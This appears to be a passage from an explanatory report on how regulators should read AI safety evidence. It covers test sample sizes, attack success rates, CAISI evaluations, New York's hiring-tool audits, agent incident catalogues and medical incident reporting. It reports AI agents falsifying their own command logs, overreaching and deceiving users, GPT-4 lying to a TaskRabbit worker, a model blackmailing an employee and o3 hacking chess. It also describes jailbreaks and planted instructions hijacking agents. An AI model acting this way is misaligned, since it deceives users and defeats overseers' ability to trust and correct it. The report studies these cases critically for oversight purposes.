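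The assumption of a halved rate is a bigger problem. If one failure in 1,000 questions is unsafe, a chatbot that fails once in 2,000 counts as acceptable. But a regulator that required a chatbot to answer 9,204 questions without a failure would reject about 99% of such chatbots.

The method works better when the two rates are far apart. With an acceptable rate of one in 100,000, as in the earlier likelihood-ratio example, the requirement drops to about 4,650 questions, and an acceptable chatbot would answer them all without a failure about 95% of the time. A regulator that must distinguish closer rates should probably allow a few failures and require a longer test.

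### Related questions and repeated answers

All these figures assume that the trials are independent. They rarely are, because testers write many questions from the same template. Suppose the 520 questions cover about 20 pairs of medicines, each phrased in about 25 ways. If the chatbot gets a pair right in 24 phrasings, it will probably get the 25th right too, so the last question adds little evidence.

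Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of questions in a group and ρ measures how strongly results within a group are correlated, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 25 questions in each group and a ρ of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 520 questions then provide as much information as about 153 independent questions (520 / 3.4), and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

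That 2% is approximate, because the design effect corrects the variance of an estimate and 153 isn't a real count of trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends a beta-binomial model instead, which lets the failure rate vary from group to group. The paper also says developers almost never publish ρ, although they could estimate it from results they already have.

A failure rate can look precise but be ambiguous when it is unclear what counts as one trial, as in Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. According to the same paper, the card reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 test prompts. Counted by prompt, the rate is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

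But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and the rate per response matters because users receive individual responses. If each of the four prompts drew between one and five harmful responses, that rate was between 0.24% and 1.2%. The card doesn't give the total number of harmful responses, which would have settled the rate. It does report that one of the prompts disrupted the model in about half of its responses, so the failures clearly clustered.

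### When two rates are comparable

Testers need far more trials to rank two models than to check one against a limit. Suppose one model fails on 1% of prompts and another on 0.5%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates that a test needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 520 prompts each, the chance is 23%. A test that size can therefore find "no significant difference" even when one model fails twice as often as the other.

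A larger sample doesn't help if the two rates measure different things. An attack success rate is the share of attempts to provoke harmful output that a judge scores as successful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that these rates can be compared only if the quantities they estimate are comparable and the tests measure those quantities accurately. They liken breaking the first condition to comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

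In a published comparison of two jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse, one succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and the other on 31%. But the testers generated 392 responses per request with the first jailbreak and scored the most promising one, while they generated only one response per request with the second. If a request has a 1% chance of working on each attempt, it has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts.

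Chouldechova and colleagues then tested Llama 2 7B Chat, a model from Meta, without a jailbreak. They gave it each plain harmful request 50 times, with settings that made its answers vary widely. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was harmful. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreaks, the best had scored 88% on the same model, with a slightly different judge. Much of that jailbreak's apparent strength may have come from the number of attempts.

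The second condition fails if the test prompts aren't harmful, and a high failure rate on them is then weak evidence about safety. The same earlier study used 160 requests that supposedly broke AI companies' rules, but one of them asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that an answer would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy for only one of the study's ten prompts about political activities.

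A judge can also distort a comparison between two models, even if it is equally accurate on both. In the paper's worked example, two systems each produce harmful output half the time, and the judge scores 80% of each system's outputs correctly. The measured rates average 60% for one system and 46% for the other, because the judge's mistakes are mostly false alarms on the first and mostly misses on the second. Another research team found this problem in its own tests, where its judges often misread a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made that mistake with other models. A regulator that ranks models therefore needs the judge's error rates for each model.

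In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which CAISI is part of, published a report on evaluation statistics. NIST's summary of the report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second has a wider confidence interval because the testers might by chance have picked easy questions. Regulators nearly always care about the wider population, and two models can differ significantly on the test but not on that population.

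The report also recommends that testers state their assumptions, and it demonstrates a generalised linear mixed model on results from 22 models. This technique estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model. It often gives narrower intervals, but it requires extra assumptions. It can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question, which would help in choosing a correction. Two chatbots could have the same 1% failure rate, but one that always fails on 1% of drug pairs needs those pairs blocked, while one that fails 1% of the time on every pair needs a more general repair.

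But the guidance largely leaves out attacks. In January 2026, CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft guidance that covers automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with automatic scoring. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies, published a best-practice document in July that excludes adversarial testing and the interpretation of results. For now, a regulator that wants to compare attack success rates will have to rely mainly on academic work.

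### The US evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI compares models by attack success rates. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and four American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their data.

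Chance could not plausibly explain a gap between 94% and 8%, even if CAISI had tried only 30 requests on each model. The factor of 12 is harder to use by itself because it could mean 60% against 5% or 6% against 0.5%, and an official would respond very differently in each case.

Officials also drew a broader conclusion from the evaluation than it can support. In the same announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", but CAISI had tested only three models from one foreign company.

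CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) makes that generalisation look even weaker. It found that publicly available attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. The model also withstood more rounds of automated attack than the other open-weight models CAISI tested (those whose weights anyone can download), but fewer than the closed American models.

The GLM-5.2 assessment avoids the mismatch that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise. CAISI tried the same 31 public hijacking attacks on every model, used one set of scenarios to pick the strongest attack for each model, and measured that attack's success on another set. Every model therefore faced an attack suited to its own weaknesses, chosen from the same number of attacks.

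Some samples were small, though. CAISI tested the models on only 30 malicious cyber requests, and a model that refused all 30 could still comply with up to 9.5% of similar requests, at 95% confidence. The charts show standard errors, which are about half the margin of error at 95% confidence. The usual formula for a standard error gives zero when no attack succeeds, so an official who wants to know how high the hijacking rate could be for a model that was "never hijacked" needs to calculate an upper bound.

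CAISI discloses that the models also ran under different conditions. In the security tests, the American models had the extra safeguards that their developers include in the public versions, such as filters for dangerous subjects. CAISI ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights without added safeguards. This is a fair comparison for a company deciding which model to install on its own servers. It doesn't show how safe Z.ai's own online service is, and CAISI warns that tests of that service might give different results.

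The choice of tests can matter as much as the conditions. In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI put the model's capabilities about eight months behind those of the best American models. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. The two used different sets of tests, so both could have scored every test correctly, and CAISI did reproduce DeepSeek's score on one test. CAISI had committed to its set before seeing any results, so it could not have picked tests because DeepSeek did badly on them. A regulator could ask developers to make the same commitment with almost no burden.

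### New York City's hiring-tool law

New York City went further than the frontier AI laws by specifying which figures companies must publish. Since July 2023 its Local Law 144 has applied to employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. They must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool.

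The main figure is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and justifies a closer look. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can report a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

*Null Compliance* (2024) studied what employers published. In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Even among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, only 14 had posted an audit report.

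These numbers can't be used to determine how many employers broke the law. The law applies only if an employer's tool replaces or substantially assists human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. An employer without a report might have no such tool, might have decided that its tool was exempt, or might be ignoring the law, and an outsider can't tell which. The researchers call this "null compliance". They could count the employers that complied, but they couldn't calculate a compliance rate because they didn't know how many employers the law covered.

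Only 9 of the 386 published ratios fell below 0.8. But *Null Compliance* cites interviews in which auditors said that many tools on the market fall short of that threshold, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The researchers can't prove that employers held back bad results, but employers would have had a reason to, since a low ratio could help someone sue them for discrimination. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day.

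The reports also left out 20% of the ratios, most often for indigenous groups. The city lets auditors omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because small samples give unstable results. If a tool selects 40% of the largest group and 6 of 20 people in a small one, the small group's ratio is 0.75, and selecting one more person would raise it to 0.875. But a percentage cutoff also lets auditors omit groups large enough to give a stable ratio, such as 1,900 people among 100,000 applicants. A minimum number of people, or a confidence interval beside each ratio, would have worked better.

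New York's State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, later examined how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Several of these could come from the same company, so the count doesn't give a rate of non-compliance either, but it suggests that the department missed most of the problems.

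The department relied on complaints to find violations, and *Null Compliance* reported no known complaints when it was published. The lack of complaints turned out to be weak evidence of compliance, because when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the department.

According to DLA Piper, the department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It will train staff to handle these complaints. Where appropriate, it will also interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. A demonstration could show whether an employer that published nothing was right to consider itself exempt.

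## Individual failures and collections of examples

An official who asks an employer to demonstrate its hiring tool will see individual cases. Most people who find a failure in an AI model can also offer only individual cases, such as a user's screenshot, a researcher's published transcript, or ten examples in a developer's report.

### What one failure proves

Suppose a pharmacist sends a regulator a transcript in which a drug-advice chatbot approves a fatal combination. If someone else asks the same question and gets the same answer, the regulator knows that this version of the chatbot can fail in this way under these conditions. Researchers call such a demonstration an existence proof. The regulator can also judge from the transcript how severe the failure is. But the transcript doesn't show how often the chatbot gives this answer, what causes it, or whether ordinary users would ever phrase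 the question that way.

Some researchers state these limits when they publish. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a model running a simulated share portfolio traded on an insider tip and then gave its manager a false explanation. The experimenters called the result "an existence proof" and drew no conclusions about how likely the behaviour was in practice.

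*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* uses a likelihood ratio to measure how strongly this kind of evidence supports the claim that the model can produce the dangerous answer under some method of questioning, over the claim that it can't. If the method has a probability ε of reporting a failure that isn't real, a reproduced failure has a ratio of 1/ε, which is 20 when ε is 5%. A clean test has a ratio close to 1 on this question, because a model that fails very rarely would usually pass too.

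Several mistakes could make up that 5%. The tester may have used a different model, misjudged the drugs, or failed to report an instruction telling the chatbot to approve everything. If a second team repeats the test with its own 5% chance of error, and the two teams' errors are unrelated, the ratio rises to 400. The ratio hardly rises if both teams looked up the drugs in the same outdated list.

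Most models will eventually fail if someone keeps trying to make them fail, as Llama 2 did for Chouldechova and colleagues. An official therefore learns little from the fact that a model can fail, and usually learns more from the conditions under which it failed.

### What makes an example usable

A famous example from 2023 is hard to interpret because its conditions weren't fully reported. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4 described an attempt to hire a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block bots. The model told the worker it was a blind person. As Summerfield and colleagues point out, people who retell the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model. OpenAI hasn't published the prompts or the transcript, so outsiders can't tell whether the researcher also hinted that the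 model should lie. The story is decent evidence that GPT-4 could write a plausible lie, but weak evidence that it would do so unprompted.

An official who receives an example should ask for:

- the full input and output, including earlier messages and any hidden instructions from the company
- the exact model version, and whether the tester used the website, an app or another company's product
- the settings, such as how much randomness the model's answers had and which tools it could use
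- the number of attempts, including those that produced safe answers
- how the sender chose this example over others
- who else has reproduced the failure, and in how many attempts

The number of attempts affects how the official should read a failed reproduction. If the chatbot approves the fatal pair once in every 50 attempts, an official who asks the question 20 times has a 67% chance of seeing only safe answers. The official might then wrongly dismiss the pharmacist's report.

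Existing reporting forms often omit basic details. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Developers said that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and the user's location, since laws differ between places. Most of the systems ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. The forms have between 7 and 53 fields, and longer ones help the recipient but discourage people from reporting. The paper's own form has six required fields and asks further questions depending on the answers. Since 2013, doctors have had a 13-item checklist for writing up single cases, according to *Case reports in medical education*.

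Examples involving agents are much harder to document, because the full output may run to thousands of actions. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do autonomously, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices (Axios, *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). They received about 1,300 transcripts, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Redwood's Greenblatt (2026). In more than 7% of these, agents had deliberately falsified the recorded results of their own commands. The falsifications the researchers saw were easy to spot, but regulators should probably ask for both the transcript and logs that the model couldn't alter.

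Even 1,300 transcripts did not settle the cause of the Hugging Face incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists what METR thinks outsiders must be able to do to explain such an incident: run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar cases. But the investigators couldn't run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. Nearly all their data came from a single week, although agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded assessing whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes worked, which an official would need to know before ordering a correction.

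### One failure compared with a clean test

An official may have to decide whether one failure is stronger evidence than a test that finds none. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* shows that the answer depends on the failure rate the official is worried about. The paper assumes that an acceptable model fails half as often as an unsafe one, the same assumption it uses in its sample-size calculation.

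Call the unsafe rate p. For 520 independent questions without a failure, the likelihood ratio is:

[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]⁵²⁰

For exactly one failure, one question must go wrong, which is twice as likely with the unsafe model, and the other 519 must go right:

2 × [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]⁵¹⁹

The failure doubles the odds that the model is unsafe, and the 519 safe answers reduce them again. When p is about 1.3 in 1,000, a clean test multiplies the odds by 0.71 and a test with one failure multiplies them by 1.41, so the two results change the odds by the same factor in opposite directions. When p is twice as high, the safe answers exactly cancel the failure. At higher values of p, a test with one failure is evidence that the model is acceptable.

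| Unsafe failure rate | No failures in 520 questions | One failure in 520 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Odds shift 13.7 times towards acceptable | 6.8 times towards acceptable |
| 1 in 200 | 3.7 times towards acceptable | 1.8 times towards acceptable |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 times towards acceptable | 1.5 times towards unsafe |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.03 times towards acceptable | 1.9 times towards unsafe |

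Exactly one dangerous answer in 520 questions counts in the chatbot's favour, though that seems perverse. An unsafe chatbot, which gives a dangerous answer to 1 in 100 questions, would fail about five times in 520, and an acceptable one between two and three times. The chance of exactly one failure is 2.8% for the unsafe chatbot and 19.3% for the acceptable one.

The result matters less for dangerous failures. In the table's top row, an "acceptable" chatbot fails once in 200 questions, which would mean 500 dangerous answers a day if it received 100,000 questions a day. A regulator would be very unlikely to accept that from a chatbot whose mistakes can kill. The unsafe rate for such failures would be far lower, so a single failure would be stronger evidence.

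The result also depends on assuming that an acceptable model fails half as often as an unsafe one. If it fails a hundredth as often, a single failure is evidence for the unsafe model as long as that model's failure rate is below about 9 in 1,000, rather than 2.7 in 1,000. Under either assumption, the official has to know that the test had 520 questions. The pharmacist's transcript doesn't come with a count of the questions asked, so the official can't apply the calculation to it.

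A single reproduced failure is strong evidence that the chatbot can fail. The official should not compare that ratio of 20 or 400 with the 1.3 for a clean test in the table. The paper warns that this comparison makes failures look far more informative than clean tests, when the two numbers apply to different questions.

### Random and selected examples

If a failure appears in 10% of outputs, the EU code's minimum of five random samples has a 41% chance of including it. If it appears in 1%, the chance is only 5%. If none of the five samples shows the failure, an official can rule out only failure rates above 45%, at 95% confidence. To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, the official would need 29 samples at a 10% failure rate and 299 at a 1% rate.

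Random samples are good for showing what a model usually does, but officials will see rare behavior only if someone selects examples of it. Selected examples can show how severe a failure gets, but not how often it happens. Five alarming transcripts could be the only failures in a million answers, or the worst of 50,000 failures. Critics will tend to send the worst examples and developers the mildest, even if every transcript is genuine.

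A sender can largely fix this by explaining how they chose the examples. For instance, "the five most dangerous of the 37 failures we found in 20,000 answers" shows the official both how severe the failures were and how often they occurred. The official can also ask for a random sample of the logged failures. If a developer has logged 300 failures, and half of a random sample of 30 could have killed someone, then probably between a third and two-thirds of all 300 could have.

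Testers also select when they design the scenario. In an Anthropic experiment, a model acting as a company's assistant blackmailed an employee after finding emails about his affair. Summerfield and colleagues note that the scenario put the model under strong pressure and ruled out other ways of meeting its goal. Even a random sample of transcripts from that experiment would therefore be weak evidence of how often the model would blackmail people in an ordinary office.

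### METR's catalogue of agent incidents

A catalogue can support broader conclusions than a single example if its compilers describe how they chose the incidents and grade them all the same way. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) relies partly on such a catalogue. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and confidential information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

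METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. Four companies took part, but they supplied only two of the cases directly, and did so anonymously. METR found 18 in its own tests of the companies' models and took the other 24 from public documents. Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, were the source of 21 of these, and an OpenAI blog post was the source of three.

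Anthropic's agents account for far more of the published incidents than any other company's, but much of the difference is more likely to come from Anthropic publishing more detail than from its agents misbehaving more often. If regulators ranked companies by such counts, every developer would have a reason to publish less.

METR coded each incident on two dimensions. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, for example by breaking out of a restricted test environment. Deception covers the steps it took to avoid detection or hide evidence. Each dimension has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. This grading is useful to regulators because it connects the failure to a safeguard they could require.

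Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, then scored the incidents within each tier. Seven of the incidents came from that model's own system card. METR published the scoring instructions and the individual scores, so a regulator could have someone else check the scoring.

In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent both overreached and deceived. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs, and METR infers that routine monitoring could have caught all of them. That inference is reasonable for these incidents, but an incident in which the agent had erased the evidence probably wouldn't be in the catalogue. METR acknowledges that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

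The catalogue doesn't give a failure rate either, because METR chose the 18 cases as the most interesting of more than 100 in which agents had cheated on its tests. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) does say that agents facing hard tasks "routinely" deceived or overreached. This claim about frequency has some separate support, because METR also counted how often agents had cheated in apparently successful attempts at long tasks.

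METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not to make them highly robust. It based this on the catalogue and on tests of the models' abilities and the companies' monitoring. It was cautious about motive. METR left tests designed to provoke misbehaviour out of the catalogue and gave little weight to artificial demonstrations. It knew of no agent outside artificial scenarios that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

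The participating companies could redact confidential information or withdraw without METR disclosing it. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it did not consider solidly defensible or particularly relevant. A regulator could use the report to justify an inquiry or a rule on monitoring internal agents, but should treat its 44 incidents as a minimum.

### The case against anecdotes

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that research on AI "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, relies too heavily on anecdotes. They compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, researchers took this as a sign of real language, but they hadn't worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance.

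Herb Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped to prove that apes could learn language, recorded every interaction between his chimpanzee Nim and its trainers. When he analysed the videos, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim's signs. A 16-sign "sentence" that Nim produced was a string of repeated requests for an orange. Funding for ape language research collapsed after Terrace published his findings.

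In AI research, too, counting how often a behavior occurs can change the conclusion. One group of researchers reported that OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 "often" cheated at chess by hacking the game. Summerfield and colleagues accept this for o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, but the figure for R1 was 8%. The first group had also counted as hacks some unexpected moves that might have been bad chess.

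Researchers can still publish examples, according to Summerfield and colleagues, but each one should come with a count of how often the behaviour occurred and a clear description of the circumstances. They also recommend control conditions, which are comparison tests that change only the suspected cause. If the chatbot approves the fatal pair when a user adds "my doctor said it's fine", testers should ask the same question without those words. If the dangerous answers then stop, the official has some evidence that the words caused them and a better idea of what correction to order.

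The main reply is that rare and severe failures usually appear first as anecdotes, before anyone has designed a test for them. Evidence from medicine strongly supports this. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed drugs withdrawn between 1953 and 2013. Case reports were the evidence for withdrawing 330 of the 462 (71%). *Case reports in medical education* adds that case reports help to identify harmful interactions between drugs, which is what the invented chatbot gives advice about.

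The drug record doesn't show that anecdotes are reliable, though. Onakpoya and colleagues studied only withdrawn drugs, so their review can't show how many case reports were false alarms. Regulators disagreed about what to do, and 39% of the drugs were withdrawn in only one country. Even after the first report of harm, the first withdrawal took a median of six years. Regulators have come to rely less on case reports, which were the evidence for 85% of withdrawn drugs launched in the 1950s but 35% (9 of 26) of those launched between 2000 and 2008.

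AI companies have also ignored early warnings of this kind. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later explained that its tests had generally looked good and users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off. ISPR's *Perils of presence* quotes the company's admission that launching anyway was "the wrong call". OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release, so its good results were little evidence against the testers' impression. But testers must often have vague misgivings that come to nothing and that nobody writes about.

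Some people argue that any sign of a catastrophic failure should count as evidence, because waiting for proof could be fatal. Summerfield and colleagues object that the severity of an outcome shouldn't change how strong we judge the evidence to be. They are right, but severity can still change what an official should do.

Suppose the official first estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that the chatbot approves a particular fatal pair, and then receives a report with a likelihood ratio of 20. The chance rises to only about 2%. But if leaving a real failure in place would do 100 times as much harm as a needless block, blocking is justified whenever the chance is above about 1%. The official can therefore order a temporary block even though the failure is still unlikely.

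A regulator can also check an anecdote about a chatbot much faster than one about a drug. Testers can ask the chatbot the pharmacist's question 3,000 times in a day, whereas it would be unethical to give a suspect drug to thousands more patients to see how many fall ill. If none of the chatbot's answers are dangerous, the failure rate for that question is probably below 1 in 1,000, and the official can decide whether that is low enough to lift the block.

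## Incident reports from systems in use

Testers could check the pharmacist's question quickly because the pharmacist had already spotted the dangerous answer. Often nobody spots a dangerous answer until a patient has followed it. The regulator may then receive an incident report, which describes harm or a near miss involving a system in use or under test. Regulators of medicines, medical devices and cars have collected incident reports for decades and have learned a lot about what can go wrong with such reports.

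### From a patient to a safety signal

Suppose the chatbot approves the fatal combination, and a man takes both medicines and is hospitalized with internal bleeding. His doctor will treat the bleeding but may never ask where he got the idea. Even if he mentions the chatbot, one of them has to think it worth reporting and know whom to tell. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a European poll in which consumers who had problems with products told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time, and a government agency only 10% of the time. If anyone reports the incident, the company behind the chatbot will therefore probably hear first.

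This is a good reason to make companies report, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for medical devices. According to the FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. They must also report malfunctions that would likely kill or seriously injure someone if they happened again, so some near misses count. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, but normally report serious injuries only to the manufacturer. Doctors and patients may report voluntarily.

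The FDA receives several hundred thousand device reports a year. It reviews them all, but the manufacturer often has to find out what happened, and users don't always cooperate. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) quotes a report in which the maker of a blood glucose monitor contacted a user several times and never got a reply. In the chatbot case, the company would need the man's conversation and his medical history, and he might not want to share either.

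One patient's bleeding could be a coincidence, since some medicines cause bleeding when taken alone. If twelve more reports arrive about the same two medicines and the same chatbot, someone should investigate. FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* describes how the agency handles such patterns for drugs. Staff regularly search the reports for patterns and enter any potential signal in a tracking system, and the agency publishes a list of new signals every quarter. Listing a drug means only that the FDA is evaluating the signal. The agency may conclude that the drug doesn't carry the risk, or it may gather more data, change the label, restrict how doctors use the drug, or take it off the market.

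Similar cases are easier to group when they are in one place. In March 2026 the FDA launched a single system to replace its separate databases for drugs, vaccines and other products. It opened to the public with nearly 33 million reports, and the FDA planned to add device reports in May.

### What a count of reports leaves out

The number of reports a regulator receives depends on three things:

reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures reported

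Suppose a chatbot answers three million questions in a month and users submit 30 genuine reports of dangerous answers. That is one report per 100,000 questions, which equals the failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that users report. If users report one dangerous answer in ten, the chatbot fails once in 10,000 questions. If they report one in 1,000, it fails once in 100. Even when the company supplies the number of questions, the regulator cannot tell from the reports alone which failure rate is correct, only that it is at least 1 in 100,000.

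Regulators usually don't know how often people use a product. Partly for this reason, FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using device reports to calculate rates, track changes in rates over time, or compare devices. It also cites under-reporting, inaccurate reports, and unverified causes. The agency's description of the same database also says that the number of reports can't by itself establish that a problem exists.

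Researchers can occasionally measure what share of incidents gets reported. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the US reached the aviation regulator's reporting systems. But such a collision is hard to miss, and airline staff know where to report it. A chatbot user who gets bad advice and comes to no harm may never find out that the advice was bad.

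Publicity also changes the share of events that people report. FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* lists publicity and a drug's time on the market among the reasons people report some events and not others. If a newspaper story about the bleeding patient raised the share reported from 1% to 5%, reports would increase fivefold even though the chatbot hadn't changed. A company that added a "report this answer" button would probably also look worse than its competitors for a while.

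Duplicates also push the count up, for instance when a patient and a manufacturer both report the same event. *The Agent Incident Registry* started with 602 candidate records about AI agents and merged 115 of them as duplicates. Merging duplicates is better than deleting them, because the second report can contain something new. In the wildlife study, reports from air traffic staff added information to 7% of the records that other people had already filed.

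### Disproportionality analysis

Drug regulators and researchers can partly make up for not knowing how many people took a drug by using disproportionality analysis. This method checks whether a particular reaction makes up an unusually large share of the drug's reports, compared with reports about other drugs.

In this invented example, a regulator has 200 reports about a new drug, 20 of which mention internal bleeding:

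| | Internal bleeding | Any other reaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Bleeding appears in 10% of the new drug's reports and 1% of the others. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a proportional reporting ratio of 10. Many researchers prefer the reporting odds ratio, which compares bleeding reports with non-bleeding reports in each row: (20/180) / (1,000/99,000) = 11. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6.9 to 17.5, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

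The ratio depends on what else is reported about the new drug, so a ratio of 10 doesn't mean that the drug makes bleeding ten times as likely. Suppose patients also send in 800 reports of mild nausea. Bleeding now accounts for 20 of 1,000 reports, and the proportional reporting ratio falls from 10 to 2, although the drug causes exactly as much bleeding as before. Whether this still counts as a signal depends on the threshold. *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination*, a study of cancer drugs from October 2026, requires at least three reports and an odds ratio whose lower confidence limit is above 1. The new drug would pass, with a lower limit of about 1.3. *Assessment of safety profile of secukinumab in real-world scenario*, a study of an immune-system drug, also requires the odds ratio and the proportional reporting ratio to both be above 2,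 and the new drug would narrowly fail.

Publicity can also distort these ratios if it affects the reporting of some reactions more than others. If a news story makes patients twice as likely to report every reaction to the drug, both cells in its row double and the ratios don't change. If the story is about bleeding, only the bleeding reports increase, and the drug looks worse. Chance also produces some signals, because regulators check so many combinations. Among 10,000 pairs of drugs and reactions with no real connection, about 250 would have a lower confidence limit above 1. A person then has to read the reports and decide which signals to investigate.

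The FDA considers reports of adverse drug reactions especially good for detecting reactions that rarely happen without the drug, and less useful for common ones or for comparing drugs of the same class. AI regulators would probably find the same with incident reports. A report that an agent deleted a company's database stands out far more than a report that a chatbot got a fact wrong.

An AI regulator could calculate these ratios for chatbots if it had enough reports and sorted them all into the same categories. It would make more sense to compare a health chatbot with other health chatbots than with one that writes software, because the health chatbot will receive a larger share of complaints about medicines even if its advice is better.

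### Reports about AI-enabled medical devices

Some AI products already fall under the FDA's device rules. Babic and colleagues studied 823 of them and found 943 linked incident reports from 2010 to 2023. A system that identifies microbes accounted for 319 of these reports, and a blood glucose monitor for 275. They don't conclude that these two products are worse than the rest. The makers of the two products may report more diligently, and nobody knows how often people used each device.

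A platform that lets hospital staff monitor patients remotely had only two reports, both about failures to send emergency alerts to the right people. Nobody was badly hurt, but another such failure could kill a patient. The glucose monitor had more reports, but many of them involved user error, such as an expired test strip. An official who reviewed the products with the most reports first would have reached the failed alerts near the end.

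None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, 32% had no date, and 30% didn't give the reporter's occupation. Among reports on medical devices in general, 22% had no date and 13% didn't give the occupation. Location matters more for AI than for most devices, because a model trained on patients in one hospital can do much worse with patients in another.

The categories were unreliable too. The FDA asks reporters to classify each event as a malfunction, an injury or a death. Only two of the 943 were deaths, both of people who used the glucose monitor, and neither report gave any reason to blame the device. In another case, a heart test missed a patient's disease, and the manufacturer traced the mistake to an analyst instead of the software. Babic and colleagues question whether this should count as an injury report. But under the FDA's rules, user error can be a factor in a reportable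 event, and a regulator would surely want to know if analysts kept making the same mistake.

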